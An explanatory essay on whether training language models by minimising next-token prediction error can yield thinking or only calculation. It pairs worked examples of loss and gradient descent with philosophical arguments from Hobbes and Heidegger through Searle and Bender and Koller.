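# Can training a neural network to minimise prediction error produce thinking, or only calculation?

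## What does it mean to train a network by minimising prediction error?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train a model by running it on an enormous body of writing, measuring the error in each prediction, and adjusting the program's internal numbers to reduce that error. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether this training can produce thinking, which most of them treat as separate from consciousness. Some argue that it produces only calculation, arithmetic on symbols that mean nothing to the system. Others reply that a simple goal can give rise to complex cognition, or that brains themselves work by minimising prediction error. Parts of the dispute depend on details of the training procedure that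 are simple enough to work through by hand.

### Networks, weights and tokens

A neural network consists of many small computing units. Each unit receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes on a single number, usually after applying a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In *Machine learning as minimization of errors*, the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen describes a unit's weights as a template. For example, a unit with a weight of +1 on the signal from unit A, 0 on the signal from B and −1 on the signal from C has a high output when A is active and C is quiet, regardless of B. Units in the next layer match their templates against the outputs of the previous layer, so late layers can respond to patterns far more abstract than anything in the raw input.

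The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the word "neural" to a 1940s model of the nerve cell and adds that today's language networks no longer draw on that biology. These networks are very large. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights, and no programmer chose their values.

Text has to be converted into numbers before a network can process it. A program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, each with its own index number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. English tokens are mostly whole words, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. For example, the twelve German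 words in the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy become 27 tokens.

Each index number then becomes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and the vectors pass through the layers. The network then outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into a *probability distribution* over next tokens. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example, simplified to four tokens, in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

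### The loss, and one update by hand

During training the developers know what came next, because the text is in front of them. They can therefore score each prediction without asking anybody to label anything. The score is the *loss*:

loss = −log(probability given to the token that actually came next)

If the network gives the right token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61 (using natural logarithms), and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The probabilities of the wrong tokens do not appear in the formula, but they still matter because all the probabilities sum to one, so raising the right token's probability lowers the total for the others. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and taking logarithms turns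 that product into a sum. Minimising the total loss is therefore the same as maximising the probability of the actual text, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a game devised by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and is told the right answer after every mistake. The network guesses tokens in the same way, over trillions of them. After each guess, the training program supplies the actual next token, whatever the network predicted, and moves on to the next position.

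Correcting the network means changing its weights, and no formula gives the best values directly. The usual method, *gradient descent*, starts from random weights. It calculates whether a tiny change to each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this with new text. Each step uses only a small batch of examples, so the direction is approximate. Hyvärinen compares this to finding a railway station in a strange city by asking a passer-by, walking a little way, and asking another. Any one of them may be wrong, but on average the walker gets closer, and much sooner than by asking everyone on the street before setting off.

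Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "all", "the" and "your", and an untrained network gives each of them a score of 0 after "So long and thanks for". The scores are equal, so each token has a probability of 1/3. The training text continues with "all", so the loss is −log(1/3), or about 1.10.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. For this loss, it equals the predicted probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the rest. For "all" that is 1/3 − 1, or −0.67. For each of the other two it is 1/3 − 0, or 0.33. A step of size 1 subtracts these numbers from the scores.

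| Token | Old score | Old probability | Outcome | Gradient | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| the | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.21 |
| your | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.21 |

The probability of "all" has risen from 0.33 to about 0.58, and the loss has fallen from 1.10 to about 0.55. A second step of the same size would bring the probability to 0.72 and the loss to 0.33. The changes get smaller even though the step size stays the same, because the gradient is the error that remains.

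A real network computes its scores from the weights and the input, so training has to correct the scores by adjusting the weights. The textbook's chapter *Logistic Regression* shows that the gradient for a weight in the last layer is the same difference between prediction and outcome, multiplied by the input that the weight carried. A weight whose input was zero therefore does not change. For earlier layers, the training program applies the chain rule of calculus repeatedly, working backwards from the output. This method is called backpropagation, and Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe it briefly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neural Nets* (2018). Because the same weights contribute to many predictions, a correction prompted by one sentence also changes what the network predicts for others. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the lowest error, because the error surface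 of a many-layered network has dips in which the procedure can get stuck.

### The lowest loss that any predictor could reach

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose that after a certain phrase 70% of writers continue with "all" and 30% with "the". A predictor that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. One that gives 50% to each averages 0.69. One that gives 99% to "all" averages 1.39, because its loss is high in the 30% of cases where the next word is "the".

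The general rule has two terms:

average loss = irreducible uncertainty of the data + gap between the network's distribution and the true one

The first term is the *entropy* of the data, 0.61 in the example. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and true distributions agree and positive otherwise. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) proves this decomposition in three lines by writing the loss as log(true probability / predicted probability) plus log(1 / true probability) and averaging each part. The entropy does not depend on the weights, so training can lower the average loss only by reducing the divergence. The best possible predictor therefore matches the true distribution.

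"True" here refers to the source of the text, which is people writing. If three in ten writers put the same falsehood at a given point, the best predictor gives that falsehood a probability of 0.3. In a milder example from Jurafsky and Martin, a network may learn to expect "he" after "The professor said that".

The result also describes an ideal case. Developers have only a sample of text, and a network that memorises it could bring its loss on that sample below the entropy of the source, so developers test on text they have held back. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) separates the remaining gap into a part due to imperfect optimisation and a part that no choice of weights in the given design could remove. Even very simple models sometimes cannot reach the floor. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) proves that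 in such cases the loss stays above the floor while the weights are finite, though it can get as close as one likes as the weights grow. This is because softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so "the" and "your" in the worked example always keep some probability, however many training steps follow.

### Objective, process and use

This mathematics does not describe how the network arrives at its probabilities. The *training objective* is the quantity that training minimises, here the average loss. The *process* is whatever the trained network does to turn the text into the distribution. According to *Deep learning*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, neither the usual talk of prediction accuracy nor the statistical reading of the loss addresses "what should be inside the neural network".

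Consider the prompt "The square root of 4 is". One network might have stored the phrase and its ending, while another might have learned a procedure for finding roots. If both give the same high probability to "2", they get the same loss, and gradient descent does not favour either on that example. Their answers would differ on a number whose root never appeared in the training text. One of the main disputes is whether a simple objective keeps the network's process simple. Keller and Eisenmann think it does not.

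The *use* people make of the output is separate again, and it varies widely. To turn a distribution into text, a program has to pick a token by some rule, add it to the input and run the network again. It may always take the most probable token, which tends to give dull and repetitive prose, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Commonly it divides the scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In the four-token example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The weights and the process that produced the scores are the same in each case. A program can also use the network as a classifier, without generating text, by feeding in a sentence from a film review and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. In so-called agents, some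 of the tokens set off a web search or a calculation by another program.

The remark that a language model "only predicts the next word" can be about its training, its output, or the process that produces the output. It accurately describes the first stage of training. It is also a fair description of the form of the output, and Jurafsky and Martin say much the same when they write of answering and instruction-following that "it's all just predicting tokens". But it does not identify the process, because many different processes end in a distribution over tokens.

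Training minimises prediction error, and it has stopped by the time anyone asks the network a question. To answer, the program splits the question into tokens, runs them through the network, picks a next token, appends it and repeats until it picks a special end token. The weights normally stay fixed throughout. There is also no error of the kind defined above, because the program has no true continuation to compare with the prediction, only the token it has just picked. A model can still pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but this changes only the context and the activity inside the network, and the effect is gone when the conversation ends. In theories of the brain as an error-minimiser, by contrast, the brain minimises error during perception itself.

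### Pre-training and post-training

The training described so far is *pre-training*, the first and largest stage, which for Llama 3.1 405B covered more than 15 trillion tokens. It produces a base model that continues text fluently but often fails to do what a user wants. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model replied with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", a plausible next line in a list of such requests. Developers address this in *post-training*. They first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, still using the next-token loss, but only on the tokens of the response. Then they show it pairs of responses ranked by people or other models, and raise the probability of the preferred one. Finally, they give it problems in mathematics and similar fields where a program can check the answer, and reward correct solutions. Current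 assistants have had both pre-training and post-training, and the later parts of post-training optimise for preferences and rewards instead of reducing prediction error. An ability seen in ChatGPT or Claude is therefore weak evidence about what prediction alone can produce, unless the base model has it too.

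## What would make a process thinking rather than calculation?

A full description of the training procedure does not settle whether the trained network thinks, because people use "thinking" to mean different things. They also disagree about what calculation is. Thomas Hobbes, one of the first to compare the two, thought reasoning was a kind of calculation. In *Of Reason and Science*, the fifth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he defined reason as "reckoning", meaning addition and subtraction, which he did not limit to numbers. In his examples, a logician adds two names to make a statement and two statements to make a syllogism, and a lawyer adds laws to facts to find out whether someone acted rightly.

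Hobbes, whom histories of AI often present as a forerunner, thought reasoning had to begin from the settled meanings of words and was never an operation on meaningless marks. He compared anyone who skipped that step to a person doing accounts without knowing what "one", "two" and "three" are worth. He called phrases such as "round quadrangle" absurd because the speaker conceives nothing but the sound. When someone sees one thing and guesses what will follow it, Hobbes said, they are reckoning without words, and he called a wrong guess an "error". People get better at such guessing through experience, and he called this skill prudence. Reason, he thought, also requires definitions and method. A network that learns only by guessing what comes next might therefore have prudence at most, although it guesses words, a case that Hobbes did not consider.

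In his *Memorial Address*, a speech of 1955, Martin Heidegger distinguished meditative thinking from "merely calculative thinking". Calculative thinking plans, organises and aims at results. It need not involve numbers, according to a line from the speech that Wilberg quotes in *As Sutras de Heidegger*. *Speaking against Number* (2005) quotes a lecture in which Heidegger traced number back to an older sense of calculating, closer to designing. In the *Postscript to "What Is Metaphysics?"*, he complained that calculation lets nothing appear except what it can count. Meditative thinking is slower. In *Discourse On Thinking*, Heidegger compares it to a farmer waiting for seed to ripen, and holds that anyone can do it by dwelling on what is close at hand. This standard is very demanding. *Heidegger's Philosophy of Science* cites his notorious remark that science does not think, so both a physicist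 at work and a language model would fail to meet it.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was mainly concerned with what people should let machines do. Just Tech's summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains that he separated deciding, which a program can do, from choosing, which takes judgment. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes him granting that computers can make legal and psychiatric decisions and may get some of them right. He objected that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The computer scientist John McCarthy took him to mean that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied this and repeated that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence.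 He thought that a computer's experience of the world would always differ from a person's, which would leave its intelligence alien to some human affairs. These views are compatible with holding that computers think.

### Smith and Han

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished *reckoning*, the "calculative prowess" of computers, from *judgment*, which he described as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Melanie Mitchell, who quotes the book at length in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), counts winning gold medals in mathematics competitions, writing complex code and conversing fluently as reckoning. Smith held that neither deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) nor any proposed successor would lead to genuine intelligence.

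Smith argued that the world does not come already divided into objects, and that an intelligence has to work to see it as made up of cups, debts and neighbours. He called this *registering* the world, and thought AI researchers had taken its results for granted. Mitchell thinks the point applies fully to language models, because the people who wrote the training text had already done the registering. Smith also required that a system be able to distinguish how things are from how they appear, that the difference matter to it, and that it take itself to be a knower. He thought existing computers fell short because their representations matter only to the people who use them.

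None of these reasons is specific to prediction. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk, Smith counts the older symbolic programs as reckoning too. A system without judgment might also still think. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, Philosophy Now's review of the book, treats reckoning and judgment as two forms of thinking. Smith himself called judgment the standard to which human thinking should aspire, which implies that much human thinking falls short of it.

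The philosopher Byung-Chul Han (2023), in *the idiots revolution*, argues that the world grips a thinker emotionally before the thinker has any concepts, and that AI cannot think because it cannot get goosebumps. Henderson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence according to Byung-Chul Han*, finds some support for this role of feeling among mathematicians, who often follow a feeling that two ideas are the same when they look for a proof. He is less sure of Han's further claim that AI can only process facts it already has, since AI systems have solved some open problems in mathematics. Han may be right about how thinking starts in people, but it does not follow that all thinking must start that way, and someone who checks a proof while completely bored is presumably still thinking.

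### "It's just maths"

These writers use "calculation" in several senses, two of which matter most for neural networks. In the broad sense, calculation is any process that can be described as computation, whatever else it may be. In the narrow sense, it is an operation on symbols or numbers that mean nothing to the system, in steps that are not guided by reasons. Only the narrow sense excludes thinking. Hobbes's lawyer calculates only in the broad sense. Heidegger's calculative thinker does not calculate in the narrow sense either, because an engineer planning a dam understands the figures and has reasons for each step.

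A popular argument shifts from the broad sense to the narrow one. It appears in *Secondary school maths showing that AI systems don’t think* (2025), a blog post from the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing education charity. The post describes a lesson by researchers in Germany and Austria that uses a toy network with one input, three nodes and one output. Pupils adjust a weight and a bias (a constant added to the weighted input), compare the output with weather data, and find that they need more nodes for a better fit. The lesson is meant to correct the belief that AI systems learn, recognise and understand, when "really it's all just maths".

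The exercise does show that a network calculates in the broad sense, which nobody in the debate denies. Concluding that it does not think also requires the premise that nothing describable by this kind of maths can think. Brains are a problem for that premise. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) traces the weighted sum in each of a network's units to a model of the nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. The model simplifies real nerve cells drastically, but more realistic models are also mathematical. If a mathematical description were enough to rule out thought, a good enough mathematical description of the brain would show that people do not think.

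A running network is electrical activity in chips, and maths describes that activity, as it also describes activity in a brain. This answers the possible objection that a network, unlike a brain, is itself maths. The description is much more complete for the chips, because engineers built them to follow the formulas. But even a complete list of the multiplications would not settle whether the process as a whole is thinking.

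In the post, the Foundation also gives a better argument that networks do not understand: the toy network fits the weather data only within the range that the data cover. If the pupils fit it to temperatures between 6 a.m. and noon, it may extend the morning's rise in a straight line and predict that midnight will be much hotter than noon. This is evidence about what this particular network has failed to pick up, and another network that is also "just maths" might do better.

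The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to separate such claims. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels, and one of his examples was a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine works out and why. A cash register adds, and addition suits shopping because the bill should not depend on the order of the items. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents prices, perhaps in decimal or binary, and what steps it follows. The implementation level covers its physical parts, which may be toothed wheels or transistors.

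At Marr's computational level, a language model assigns probabilities to next tokens. At the implementation level, it is a set of chips doing multiplications and additions, and calling it "just maths" adds little to that description. Neither description covers the algorithmic level, which concerns the model's representations and the steps it carries out. Whether a network that completes "The square root of 4 is" has stored the phrase or works out the root is a question about this level. Similarly, every operation in a chess program is an operation on ones and zeros, but it is also true, and far more informative, that the program compares moves and the replies to them. Marr's levels do not prove that any network thinks, but they explain how someone can accept all the mathematics in the school lesson and still not know whether a network does.

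### Four criteria and three test cases

Philosophers have proposed at least four things to look for at the higher levels. The table applies them to a pocket calculator, an insect, and a person dividing 7,254 by 31 on paper. The verdicts are rough, and some are open to dispute.

| Criterion | Pocket calculator | Insect | Person doing long division |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with content | Only on weak definitions | Yes, on most definitions | Yes |
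| Steps that respond to reasons | No | Narrowly, if at all | Yes, unless working by rote |
| Generality and recombination | Only within arithmetic | Limited | Yes |
| Commitment to the world | No | Has something at stake, but lacks judgment | Yes for the person, though the sum does not require it |

A state has *content* if it is about something, so that it can be right or wrong. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions for content from the philosophical literature. The state should carry information about the world and help to cause behaviour. Reasoning with it should follow the patterns people expect of beliefs and desires. Its structure should mirror the structure of what it represents, and it should owe its role to a selection process, such as evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, but leave open whether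 the models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires.

A calculator does well on some of these. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so when, under normal background conditions, the state makes it certain. If a calculator's memory holds the pattern for 7, then somebody has almost certainly pressed the 7 key or entered a sum that comes to 7. The pattern also helps to cause the display. But a thermometer carries information too, so if this condition were enough, very many things would have content. Critics usually object that the calculator's patterns stand for numbers only because designers and users treat them that way. A honeybee has no such users. After finding food, it returns to the hive and dances at an angle that indicates the food's direction relative to the sun. The state that guides the dance carries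 information, and bees evolved to have it because it helps them find food.

Thinking requires not just states with content, which could follow one another at random, but states that lead to others because they support them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required something like this of mental representations, and the argument from rationality, an old objection to materialism, depends on it. In the long division, 31 goes into 72 twice and leaves 10, and bringing down the 5 gives 105. If the person writes 2 as the next digit, 43 is left, so another 31 would fit and the digit should have been 3. Someone who notices this and corrects the digit is responding to a reason. A pupil who has memorised the rule that the remainder must be smaller than the divisor would make the same correction without knowing why. Asking whether dividing by 29 would give a larger or a smaller answer might help tell the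 two people apart. The calculator displays the right answer, 234, every time, but if a fault made it display 235, nothing in an ordinary calculator would detect the mistake.

Insects are harder to classify as thinking or calculating. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp leave a cricket at the entrance to its burrow while it inspected the inside. He moved the cricket a short distance, and the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. The wasp did this about forty times. Fabre also found wasps that broke off the routine after two or three rounds. Writers on the mind mention these less often than the first wasp, which they have often used as an example of mindless routine.

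*Generality* is the ability to recombine concepts. Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that someone who can think that the dog is wet, and can think about the cat, must be able to think that the cat is wet. Critics of the theory that brains work by minimising prediction error rely on a related point, and Bishop likewise connects genuine understanding with applying knowledge from one domain in another. A calculator can handle sums that nobody has entered before, but it can only do more arithmetic with the results. A person who divides 7,254 by 31 and gets 234 can also tell 31 colleagues what each of them owes on a bill of £7,254. A bee's dance can combine many directions with many distances, but it shows little sign of the wider recombination Evans described. Generality comes in degrees, so it is unlikely to give a sharp boundary between thinking and calculation.

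Smith's demand for *commitment to the world* is the strictest of the four, and Han's goosebumps are close to it. A bee that gets the direction wrong may starve, so it has something at stake, though presumably no idea of itself as a knower. The person doing the sum is a harder case, because long division is clearly reckoning, and Smith could say only that a being capable of judgment is doing it. Commitment is then a feature of the whole person and does not distinguish one mental process from another. If the person cared about nothing for an afternoon and did the division anyway, they would still be working something out. The criterion seems more useful for deciding whom to trust with an important decision, which was Weizenbaum's concern, than for defining thought.

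The criteria of content and reasons together give a modest definition of thinking as moving between states that are about something, in ways that depend on what they are about. This definition makes thinking the opposite of calculation in the narrow sense, but compatible with calculation in the broad sense. It also allows for thinking that is limited in range or matters little to the thinker.

### Thinking without consciousness

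The modest definition does not mention experience, and many authors leave it out deliberately. People still believe that Paris is in France when they are in dreamless sleep. They sometimes wake up with the solution to a problem, having apparently made progress on it without being aware of it. If such states and steps can be mental, thinking does not seem to require experience at every point. Leaving experience out is also practical, because researchers can look for information, causes and patterns of inference inside a network but have no agreed test for experience. Goldstein and Levinstein ask about beliefs, desires and intentions, and mention consciousness as something more that a being might need before anyone could harm it.

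Other philosophers hold that a state can be about something only because of its connection to conscious experience. They may say that the sleeper's belief counts as a belief because the sleeper could bring it to mind on waking. On this view, a network with no capacity for experience could not think, however well it met the four criteria, so we would have to settle whether machines can be conscious before asking how training affects their thinking.

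### The case against all programs

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that no program is sufficient for understanding. In his thought experiment, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" (quoted in Bishop).

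The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would then be running a second system in his head, which could understand Chinese even if he did not. Others propose connecting the program to cameras and limbs, which would tie its symbols to things in the world. Searle thought the cameras would only send more symbols into the room.

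Daniel Dennett, among others, distrusted the intuition behind Searle's Chinese room because the story makes the work seem so small. To produce one token by hand from Llama 3.1 405B, the man in the room would need roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or about 810 billion operations. At one operation a second, without sleep, that would take him more than 25,000 years. Slowness does not refute Searle, who was making a point of principle. But his argument relies on our confidence that the whole system understands nothing, and it is hard to see what would give anyone that confidence about a system this large.

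Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, supports the same conclusion with two further arguments. One, from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has some true statement it cannot prove. They argue that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so mathematical insight is not the running of a formal system. The standard reply is that the mathematician sees only that if the system is consistent, the statement is true, and the system can prove this conditional too.

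Bishop calls the other argument "dancing with pixies". Suppose that running a certain program is enough for conscious experience. On a given input, the program goes through a fixed series of states, say A, B, A, C. A clock goes through 1, 2, 3, 4. If A stands for "1 or 3", B for 2 and C for 4, then the clock has gone through the same series. By this method almost any object runs every program, so there would be conscious minds, the pixies, in every clock and stone. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that running a program is not enough for conscious experience. David Chalmers and others reply that a system runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right states on a different input, which the clock would not. Bishop answers that states which never occur cannot affect what a system feels now. Both sides are arguing about conscious experience, so someone who believes thinking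 is possible without consciousness can accept Bishop's conclusion.

Even if all of these arguments succeed, they give no reason to think that predicting the next token is a worse training objective than any other, because they would rule out a thinking program however it was made. The rulebook in Searle's room could contain rules that a programmer wrote by hand in 1975, the weights that Meta obtained by training on 15 trillion tokens, or a simulation of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, a case that Searle considered and also rejected. By Searle's argument, the man understands no Chinese in any of these cases, and training by reward would only give him a different book. Bishop's one objection specific to neural networks is that they represent everything as points in a continuous space, and he asks what the natural ordering of "banana" and "door" could be. But points in a space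 of several hundred dimensions can be close in some respects and far apart in others without any single ordering, and a network trained on a different objective would use the same kind of space.

In the title of his paper, Bishop replies to critics who blame the method. The computer scientist Judea Pearl complained that the achievements of deep learning amount to "just curve fitting", and wanted machines to reason about causes. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis called for systems with a built-in grasp of time, space and causality. Bishop thinks no such change would produce understanding. Pearl, Marcus and Davis think it matters how a system learns and what its designers build into it, so their objections do bear on training by prediction.

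## What are the arguments that prediction training yields only calculation?

Critics who blame the training method usually rely, openly or not, on an argument of this kind:

1. Training by prediction rewards a network only for accurate predictions.
2. Accurate prediction needs only correlations between tokens.
3. Thinking needs more than correlations between tokens.
4. Therefore training by prediction cannot produce thinking.

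Premise 1 is true of pre-training, but the conclusion does not quite follow, because training might give a network more than accurate prediction needs. A critic has to add the premise that training never does this. Opponents reply that an objective does not determine the process a network uses to meet it.

Premise 2 is hard to assess because "correlation" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, two things correlate if one tends to rise or fall with the other. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses two coins and each time writes down both results, followed by "same" or "different". Neither coin alone gives any clue to the word, so neither correlates with it in the strict sense. But the two results together determine the word, so a predictor has to use both together to get it right every time. In the loose sense, a correlation is any statistical dependence, including this one. Premise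 2 is then true, because whatever makes text predictable is a dependence of some kind. But the links between a long division and its answer, and between the premises of a proof and its conclusion, are also correlations in the loose sense. Once "correlations" include those, premise 3 is much less obvious.

Most of the critics defend premise 3 but differ over what is missing. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller say it is meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, 2025) say it is intentions, and Stoljar and Zhang (*Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, 2024) say it is a correct response to evidence. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, 2026) support premise 2, because they hold that such networks yield only correlations. Højer (*On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, 2025) supports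 both premises.

### Learning from form alone

Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. They defined *form* as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker is trying to convey.

Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place, and it handles small talk well. A then invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B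 thinks. The octopus could not build it, but it can reply with the sort of praise B has given before. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and A finds out that something is wrong.

The story contains two claims, that the octopus does not understand and that its ignorance will eventually show. Later models have weakened the second claim. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, a similar plea for help, its continuations were useless, but a current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a modern model's training text includes a great deal about bear attacks and about tying things to sticks. Bender and Koller can reply that a better-informed octopus still understands nothing. That may be right, but the bear example would no longer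 be evidence for it.

The remaining claim is about reference. The octopus has had no contact with bears, so nothing connects its use of "bear" to them. Critics point out that people talk about Aristotle without having met him. That is fair, but these people have encountered many other things their words name, and the octopus has encountered none. Some philosophers would add that it has never acted on any of them either. Bender and Koller therefore identify a common route to meaning that a network trained only on text lacks, but they do not show that it is the only route. Their point also has less force for the many current models that are also trained on images.

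*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and two other colleagues, introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by probability. The paper is mostly about the social and environmental harms of large models, but it also describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning, and warns that readers supply the meaning themselves.

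The claim that language models are parrots is false if parroting means repeating stored text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) compare this reading to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up each input in a giant database of every possible exchange. Language models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they also produce text found nowhere in their training data, and that their capacity for memorising is limited. More careful sceptics hold that the models do well on cases similar to their training examples and badly on others. Unlike the comparison to parrots, this claim can be tested for a particular model and task. The warning against inferring sympathy from a chatbot's well-worded condolences still holds.

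### "We designed and built them"

Mysterianism is the view that people cannot understand the human mind. Guest and colleagues object to extending this view to neural networks, which engineers designed. They point out that experts know a network's structure, its purpose and the mathematical function it should approximate. Nobody can predict everything a network will do, but they argue that this doesn't make it a mystery, because the same is true of pendulums and databases. They also compare each unit in a network to logistic regression, a standard statistical model, and suggest that someone who understands one unit understands thousands. On this view, a network is a very large statistical model, and statistical models provide only correlations.

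*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the opposite position, that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Engineers choose the layers, the loss and the data, but gradient descent sets the weights, and researchers typically do not know how the finished model performs a given task. Both descriptions are accurate, because what Guest and colleagues list belongs to Marr's computational and implementation levels and does not specify which algorithm the trained network follows.

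The coins show why understanding one unit is not enough. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and suppose that a single unit has to signal "different" when its weighted sum is above zero and "same" when it is below. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the constant *c*. The unit then has to satisfy four conditions:

- heads, tails: a + c > 0
- tails, heads: b + c > 0
- tails, tails: c < 0
- heads, heads: a + b + c < 0

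Adding the first two gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives a + b + 2c < 0. No weights can satisfy both, so no single unit can compare the coins. Three units can if one responds to at least one head, the second responds only to two heads, and the third responds when the first is active and the second is not. Someone who knew how each unit works would still have to look at the weights to find out whether a particular network compares the coins.

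Guest and colleagues are right that ignorance of how these systems work is not evidence that they think, although enthusiasts commonly argue from it that the systems may well have minds. But knowing a network's arithmetic is not evidence against thinking either, and the claim that the network provides only correlations has the same two senses as premise 2.

### Language models as Markov kernels

Højer states the charge of "only correlations" mathematically. A process is *Markov* if what happens next depends only on its present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, a player's next square depends only on the current square and the dice. A *Markov kernel* is a rule that takes a state and returns a probability distribution over what comes next. A language model's state is the text in its context window (the most text it can process at once), and its kernel takes that text and returns a distribution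 over next tokens.

Højer calls the kernel implicit because no one has written it out as a table or could do so. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of only 1,000 tokens, the table would need 10^5000 rows, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. The network therefore has to calculate the row for each context it receives.

After surveying definitions, Højer takes reasoning to be thinking about something logically and systematically. He then proposes two ways to measure how close a kernel κ comes to logical behaviour. Rewording a text *x* without changing its logic should hardly change the prediction:

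distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | reworded x) ≤ ε

The distance is half the sum of the differences in probability across all tokens. If a model gives "Ann" 0.9 and "Bob" 0.1 after "Ann is taller than Bob. The taller one is", and gives them 0.7 and 0.3 after "Bob is shorter than Ann. The taller one is", the distance is 0.2. And if a logical rule leads from *x* to *y*, the model should give *y* a probability close to 1:

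κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

A perfect logician would have ε and δ at zero. Next-token training pushes the model to match its data, not directly towards those values, so the model picks up logical patterns only as far as the data contain them, and nothing guarantees that they will hold in a new case. Højer concludes that people should say language models make inferences, in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample, and not that they reason.

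Almost any system can be described as a Markov kernel. A program that reads premises and always prints a valid conclusion is one too, with ε and δ both zero. Even a person fits the description, if the state includes everything about their brain and surroundings at that moment. The description doesn't specify how a system gets from state to distribution, so Højer's case has to rest on the missing guarantee.

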